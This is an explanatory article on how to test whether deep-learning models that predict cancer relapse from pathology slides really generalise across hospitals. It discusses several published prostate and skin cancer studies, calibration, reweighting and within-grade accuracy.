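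Researchers can then compare the effects of the edits that pass with those of the rescanning and restaining experiments. Turning separate glands into fused ones, which changes Gleason pattern 3 into pattern 4, should raise the relapse score by much more than sending the same tumour to another laboratory changes it. If the two move the score by similar amounts, a doctor can't tell whether a high score comes from a worse tumour or a darker slide.

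## Testing at other hospitals and among patients of the same grade

Restaining or rescanning a laboratory's own slides leaves the patients, their treatment and their follow-up unchanged. Testing at a hospital that supplied no training images changes all of these, as well as how the slides are prepared. If accuracy holds there, the classifier probably doesn't depend on traces of the first hospital's slide preparation, because a second laboratory is unlikely to have the same link between, say, a pale stain and a good outcome. A drop in accuracy is much harder to interpret, because any of these changes could have caused it.

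### How accuracy can drop when nothing is wrong with the model

A hypothetical model predicts relapse from tumour grade alone. It gives men with low-grade tumours a 10% risk and men with high-grade tumours a 40% risk, and both figures are correct at its home hospital. The other three hospitals in the table each differ from the home hospital in one respect. Each of the four hospitals has 1,000 patients.

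| Hospital | Low-grade men (relapse rate) | High-grade men (relapse rate) | AUROC | Predicted relapses | Actual relapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 600 (10%) | 400 (40%) | 0.71 | 220 | 220 |
| More advanced cases | 100 (10%) | 900 (40%) | 0.56 | 370 | 370 |
| More radiotherapy after surgery | 600 (10%) | 400 (20%) | 0.60 | 220 | 140 |
| Lower PSA threshold for relapse | 600 (20%) | 400 (50%) | 0.67 | 220 | 320 |

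The model identifies the grade correctly every time, and stain and scanner don't affect its predictions. Its AUROC still falls from 0.71 at the home hospital to as little as 0.56 elsewhere. At the second hospital, most men have the same grade, so the model can't separate them by risk. At the third, radiotherapy prevents half of the relapses among high-grade men. The fourth counts small PSA rises as relapses, which the home hospital would not.

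The last two columns show calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. The hospital with the lowest AUROC has perfect calibration because each man's risk is still what the model predicts. A low AUROC with good calibration in every grade therefore suggests a different patient mix. Poor calibration is harder to interpret, because differences in treatment, a different definition of relapse and a darker stain can all cause it.

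### A skin cancer model that failed in Munich

Pisula, Helbig and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable, federated deep learning model predicts disease progression risk*, studied cutaneous squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. They first trained a model on patients from Cologne alone to predict whether the cancer would return or spread. Its AUROC was 0.92 on other Cologne patients but 0.46 on 51 patients from Munich, no better than guessing. For 35 patients from Bonn, the paper gives 0.90 in one place and 0.84 in another. (The average of 0.65 for the two outside hospitals in the abstract fits the lower figure.)

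Pisula and colleagues attribute the failure in Munich to differences in tissue processing. The embeddings of Cologne and Munich slides looked clearly different, but cell measurements and most clinical characteristics were similar. The team scanned the slides with Hamamatsu NanoZoomer scanners, so staining is a likelier cause than the brand of scanner.

The difference in embeddings is weak evidence, because the hospital can nearly always be identified from embeddings, even when a classifier works well there. The hospitals also differed in tumour grade and patient selection. In Munich, where the model failed, 39% of tumours had one of the two most severe grades, compared with 15% in Cologne and 14% in Bonn. Cologne included everyone treated over ten years and counted progression within two years, whereas Munich started from patients whose cancer had progressed and added a random group whose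 cancer had not. These differences alone would probably not lower the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.46. Tissue processing remains the most plausible main cause, but the study doesn't isolate its effect.

The good result in Bonn may be partly an artefact. When a patient had several slides, the model used the one with the highest predicted risk, which gives patients with many slides more chances of a high score. Bonn supplied 105 slides from patients who progressed and 28 from those who did not. The paper gives the number of Bonn patients who progressed as 21 in one place and 14 in another. If it was 21, they had five slides each on average and the others had two. If a model gave every slide a random score, a patient with five slides would have a higher top score than a patient with two 5/7 of the time, for an AUROC of about 0.71. If 14 patients progressed, the same model's AUROC would be about 0.85.

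Slides from one patient tend to get similar scores, so the real effect is probably smaller. Larger tumours may also produce more slides, so the number of slides may carry some real information. Using one randomly chosen slide per patient would show how much of the accuracy in Bonn remains. Both groups in Cologne had about one slide per tumour, so the problem would not have appeared there.

The team then trained the model on all three hospitals with federated learning, in which each hospital trains on its own patients and shares only the model's weights. The AUROC rose by 63% in Munich, to about 0.75, and was 0.82 across all three hospitals. The improvement doesn't identify what caused the poor performance in Munich, because the new training included Munich's stain, grades and patient selection at the same time. If the team set aside a fifth of each hospital's patients, as the paper describes,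 the new Munich figure is also based on only about ten people.

### A procedure for separating the causes

An assessor can rule out several explanations before blaming the stain.

1. Use one definition of relapse. Recalculate the outcome at every hospital from the original PSA values, with the same threshold and length of follow-up.
2. Report accuracy for each hospital separately, since pooling can reward a model for recognising the hospital, just as it can with scanners.
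3. Test a clinical baseline, such as a model with grade, stage and PSA, on the same men. If it loses as much accuracy as the image model, the patients or the outcome are probably harder to predict. If only the image model gets worse, the images are the likelier cause.
4. Match or reweight the patients so that their grade, stage, PSA and year of surgery resemble those at the home hospital.
5. Compare predicted with actual risk within each grade, and record how many men had radiotherapy soon after surgery.
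6. If an unexplained loss remains, have the home laboratory cut and stain new sections from some of the outside hospital's tissue blocks. If accuracy recovers on the new slides, the acquisition was at fault.

The fourth step weights each man by the share of men with his grade at the training hospital divided by the share at the outside hospital. At the hypothetical hospital with more advanced cases, a man with low-grade disease gets a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6, and a man with high-grade disease gets 0.4/0.9 = 0.44. The weighted AUROC returns to 0.71, so patient mix explains the whole loss.

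Reweighting makes the result less precise, because a few men now count for a lot. The effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

1,000² / (100 × 6² + 900 × 0.44²) ≈ 265

The 1,000 men therefore provide about as much information as 265 men with equal weights. If the outside hospital had no low-grade patients, reweighting couldn't work.

Treatment is harder to adjust for. Doctors offer radiotherapy to the men they consider most at risk, so leaving out the treated men also removes many of the dangerous tumours.

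Pisula and colleagues compared their model with a clinical baseline in Cologne, where the baseline's AUROC was 0.63, but they don't report a result for the baseline in Munich. If its AUROC had stayed near 0.63 there, the evidence for tissue processing as the explanation would be much stronger than the evidence against it.

### One training hospital, four groups of test patients

In March 2026, Grisi, Faryna and colleagues published a larger study, *Deep learning from routine histology improves risk stratification for biochemical recurrence*. They trained prostate cancer models on whole-slide images from 508 patients at Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen and tested them on four groups of men. They call all four test groups external, but one consists of 100 other men from Nijmegen. The rest come from an American screening trial, a hospital in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, and Cologne.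 Each group's slides went through a different make of scanner.

The table covers two of the four image models that the team compared for turning patches into embeddings. Prost40M is a small model that the team had pretrained on prostate slides from Nijmegen and The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), and Virchow2 is a large foundation model pretrained on 3.1 million slides. "Mixed" means that the team trained the relapse model on 298 TCGA patients as well as the 508 from Nijmegen. Each figure is a concordance index averaged over five training runs.

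| Test patients | Prost40M, Nijmegen only | Prost40M, mixed | Virchow2, Nijmegen only | Virchow2, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijmegen (100) | 0.646 | 0.717 | 0.692 | 0.705 |
| United States (723) | 0.573 | 0.685 | 0.701 | 0.655 |
| Belo Horizonte (421) | 0.496 | 0.663 | 0.663 | 0.621 |
| Cologne (330) | 0.626 | 0.682 | 0.671 | 0.713 |

A classifier that used Virchow2 and was trained at one hospital, in Nijmegen, was similarly accurate on three continents. A shortcut specific to Nijmegen is very unlikely to explain that result, but a practice shared by many hospitals, such as keeping more tissue from larger tumours, still could.

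Prost40M did no better than chance in Belo Horizonte. Virchow2 scored 0.663 on the same men, with the same treatment and definition of relapse, so relapse there could be predicted from the slides. Testing a second image model is therefore another useful control. The comparison here suggests that Prost40M's embeddings worked poorly on the Brazilian slides, although the two models might also rely on different tissue structures.

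Grisi and colleagues suggest that Prost40M tended to exploit correlations specific to Nijmegen, and that adding TCGA patients to the training set corrected this. Sensitivity to unfamiliar slides fits the results better, because the score at the training hospital rose from 0.646 to 0.717, as it also rose for the Hamburg models of Westhaeusser and colleagues. The same caveat applies, because the extra patients made the training set 59% larger. Adding 298 more men from Nijmegen instead would show how much the number of patients matters. Mixed training also caused a statistically clear drop in Virchow2's performance on the American patients.

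### Tissue that raises or lowers the predicted risk

To find out what the Virchow2 model used, Grisi and colleagues applied occlusion, removing one image tile at a time. From each of the 100 Nijmegen test patients, they took the ten tiles that raised the predicted risk most and the ten that lowered it most. They arranged these tiles on a t-SNE map and chose five clusters for a pathologist to examine.

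Two of the three risk-raising clusters contained cribriform glands, fused glands or single tumour cells, all known signs of aggressive cancer. One of the two risk-lowering clusters was mostly benign tissue.

The other two clusters are harder to explain. One raised the predicted risk although it contained mostly muscle and connective tissue and little or no cancer. According to the main text, this suggests that the model found prognostic information outside the tumour. A figure caption gives a more cautious explanation, that the model may partly use non-tumour features specific to a patient or slide. The other cluster lowered the predicted risk although some of its tiles showed cribriform glands.

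The team used only Nijmegen slides for this analysis, to keep differences between hospitals out of the clusters. That doesn't remove differences within Nijmegen, where the operations took place between 1992 and 2012. If most of the connective-tissue tiles came from a few years, staining would be a plausible explanation. Repeating the analysis in Cologne and Belo Horizonte would show whether the same kind of tissue raises the risk there. Only one pathologist reviewed the tiles, and the team calls for a blinded review by several experts across hospitals.

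### An image score that held steady while the patients got easier

Camilloni, Micoli and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based Prediction of Biochemical Recurrence from Biopsy and Prostatectomy Samples*, trained models on biopsies taken before surgery from 676 men in Stockholm. They tested one model that used age, PSA and grade, one that used images, and one that used both. The table shows AUROCs for relapse within five years.

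| Patients | Clinical only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, cross-validation | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| LEOPARD, Nijmegen (508) | – | 0.64 | – |
| CHIMERA, Nijmegen (95) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| TCGA (379) | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

In two of the outside groups, the image model had the same AUROC as in Stockholm, 0.70. The clinical model's AUROC rose from 0.70 in Stockholm to 0.80 and 0.76 in these groups. Relapse was apparently easier to predict there, perhaps because the grade came from the whole prostate rather than a biopsy. The image model was as good as the clinical model in Stockholm but 6 to 10 points worse in these groups, a gap that can't be seen from the image model's AUROC alone.

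The images may not explain all of that, because a model trained on thin biopsy samples was applied to slides from whole prostates. The CHIMERA figures are also uncertain. The image model's 95% confidence interval there runs from 0.54 to 0.84.

The LEOPARD patients are the same 508 men on whom Grisi and colleagues trained their models, but the two papers define relapse differently. Camilloni and colleagues define it as a single PSA value of at least 0.1, while Grisi and colleagues, some of whom work at the hospital that released the data, define it as two consecutive values of at least 0.2. An assessor who relied on the published descriptions could easily compare two different outcomes without noticing.

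### A loss of accuracy without a change of hospital

The CHIMERA patients come from a competition described in *CHIMERA Challenge* (Spaans, Chia and colleagues, 2026). Teams received slides, MRI scans and clinical data for 95 men from two hospitals in Nijmegen. The organisers then tested the teams' models on 149 other men from the same hospitals.

One team's model, which used slides and clinical data, had a concordance index of 0.877 in the team's own evaluation but 0.645 on the organisers' 23 validation patients. Another team's model fell from 0.861 to 0.720 on the test patients. A change of hospital can't explain either drop. More likely causes are that the training set was small and that the teams chose between designs using the same men. A model's result at another hospital should therefore be compared with its accuracy on patients from the original hospital who were not used to train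 it or choose its design.

The three best models in the competition used only age, PSA and the pathologist's findings, such as grade and lymph node involvement. They scored 0.728 to 0.740, compared with 0.689 to 0.720 for the three models that also used images. Only 45 of the test patients relapsed, so chance could explain the ranking.

When Spaans and colleagues replaced the pathologist's findings with random values, the clinical models dropped to between 0.49 and 0.55. The teams with image models retrained them without those findings, and the models still scored 0.676 to 0.688. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody retrained the clinical models. One team's further experiments avoid this problem, since it retrained its model for each combination of data:

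| Data | Concordance index |
|---|---|
| Age, PSA and earlier treatment | 0.506 |
| Slides | 0.646 |
| All clinical data, including the pathologist's findings | 0.683 |
| Slides and all clinical data | 0.708 |

The slides seem to contain much of the same information as the pathologist's report. Adding them to the report improved the index by only 0.025, which could easily be due to chance in a test of this size.

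### When the cue is real biology

A model can rely on biology and still not do what its developers think. Dawood and colleagues examined models that predict molecular markers, such as gene mutations, from stained slides (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, March 2026). The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

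Mutations in the gene BRAF, for example, often occur in tumours with microsatellite instability, the genetic defect in some bowel cancers. A model trained to detect BRAF mutations may recognise the instability instead. It will then miss mutated tumours without the instability and wrongly flag unstable tumours without the mutation. The University of Warwick's press release about the study, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, calls this a shortcut. The word is used more broadly here than for stain or scanner effects, because the instability is a real property of the tumour.

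Dawood and colleagues looked for such cues by measuring accuracy within groups of patients who share a characteristic. Accuracy fell substantially within high-grade breast cancers, for example, and within bowel tumours with microsatellite instability. In some tasks the image models were right just over 80% of the time, while predictions from tumour grade alone were right about 75% of the time.

These results don't transfer directly to relapse. A BRAF test is supposed to detect one mutation, so relying on anything else is a fault. Relapse has many causes, and a relapse classifier should use grade. The method still applies, though. A classifier that has relearned grade will highlight tumour, keep its predictions when the scanner changes and work at other hospitals, so none of those tests would show that it merely repeats what the pathologist has already reported.

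### Comparing men with the same grade

The hypothetical model that uses only grade has an AUROC of 0.71 at its home hospital. It gives every man of the same grade the same score, so its within-grade AUROC is 0.5. An assessor can calculate a real classifier's within-grade AUROC by counting only pairs of men with the same grade and combining the results from all grades. If the classifier had an overall AUROC of 0.71 and a within-grade AUROC of 0.52, it would mostly be reproducing grade. A within-grade AUROC of 0.66 would show that it was also using something else.

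The second figure is less certain than the first because, at the invented home hospital, only 70,800 of the 171,600 pairs contain two men of the same grade. A single grade can also have too few men or relapses to analyse. Among the Cologne patients of Grisi and colleagues, none of the 22 men in the lowest grade group relapsed, and the team excluded the fourth group because it had only 21 men.

A permutation test shows whether the accuracy within grades could be due to chance. The assessor repeatedly shuffles the scores among men of the same grade and recalculates the overall AUROC each time. Shuffling keeps the link between score and grade but breaks any further link with relapse. If the real AUROC is no higher than most of the shuffled ones, there is no evidence that the scores add information about relapse beyond grade.

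Accuracy within a grade doesn't prove that a classifier has found new biology. Pathologists disagree about grades, so some men recorded as grade group 2 would be placed in group 3 by another pathologist. A classifier that measures grade more consistently would give these men higher risk scores, which could help patients, without detecting anything beyond grade. Having several pathologists regrade the slides and repeating the analysis with their consensus grades would reduce this effect.

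### Adding the score to grade and stage

Stratifying by grade, stage and PSA at once would leave only a handful of men in each group. The usual alternative is a survival model that contains both the established predictors and the image score. Grisi and colleagues used CAPRA-S, a scale from 0 to 12 that combines PSA and grade with four signs of how far the tumour has spread. Their model is

relapse rate at time t = h₀(t) × exp(β₁ × CAPRA-S + β₂ × image score)

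where h₀(t) is the rate for a man whose two scores are both zero. The hazard ratio, exp(β₂), shows how much the relapse rate rises when the image score rises by one unit and CAPRA-S stays the same. A value of 1 would mean that the image score adds nothing. The results below are for the models with mixed training, whose scores the team averaged over the five runs.

| Test patients | CAPRA-S alone | With Prost40M score | Hazard ratio | With Virchow2 score | Hazard ratio |
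|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijmegen | 0.725 | 0.788 | 1.80 | 0.774 | 1.61 |
| United States | 0.761 | 0.779 | 1.32 | 0.765 | 1.25 |
| Belo Horizonte | 0.772 | 0.788 | 1.21 | 0.779 | 1.02 |
| Cologne | 0.747 | 0.749 | 1.31 | 0.760 | 1.52 |

All the hazard ratios except Virchow2's in Belo Horizonte were statistically significant, but the concordance index outside Nijmegen rose by at most 0.018. In Cologne, the Prost40M score had a hazard ratio of 1.31 but raised the index by only 0.002, so a score can add independent information while hardly changing which men rank as most at risk.

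Some of these gains may be overestimated. The team fitted β₁ and β₂ on the same patients it used to measure the improvement, which slightly favours the combined model. When the records didn't show whether tumour had reached the cut surface of the prostate, the team inferred it from the tumour's stage. This could make CAPRA-S less accurate and so inflate the improvement from adding the image score.

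Camilloni and colleagues ran a similar test with their combined model. Adding its score to CAPRA-S raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.83 in the CHIMERA group and from 0.76 to 0.79 in TCGA, and the fit improved significantly in both groups (p = 0.004). But the combined model's score already includes age, PSA and grade, so the improvement may not come from the images. Adding the image-only score to CAPRA-S would show whether it does.

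The hospital where an assessor measures added value also matters, because a site-specific shortcut can add to grade too. For example, the colour of a microarray block may help to predict relapse among men with the same grade and stage. The largest gains in the four-group study were in Nijmegen, where most of the training patients came from. Only 100 patients were tested there, so chance may explain much of the difference, but site-specific variation may also contribute. A gain over grade and stage measured only in Hamburg could likewise depend on site-specific variation, whereas a gain in New York could not come from the colours of Hamburg's blocks.
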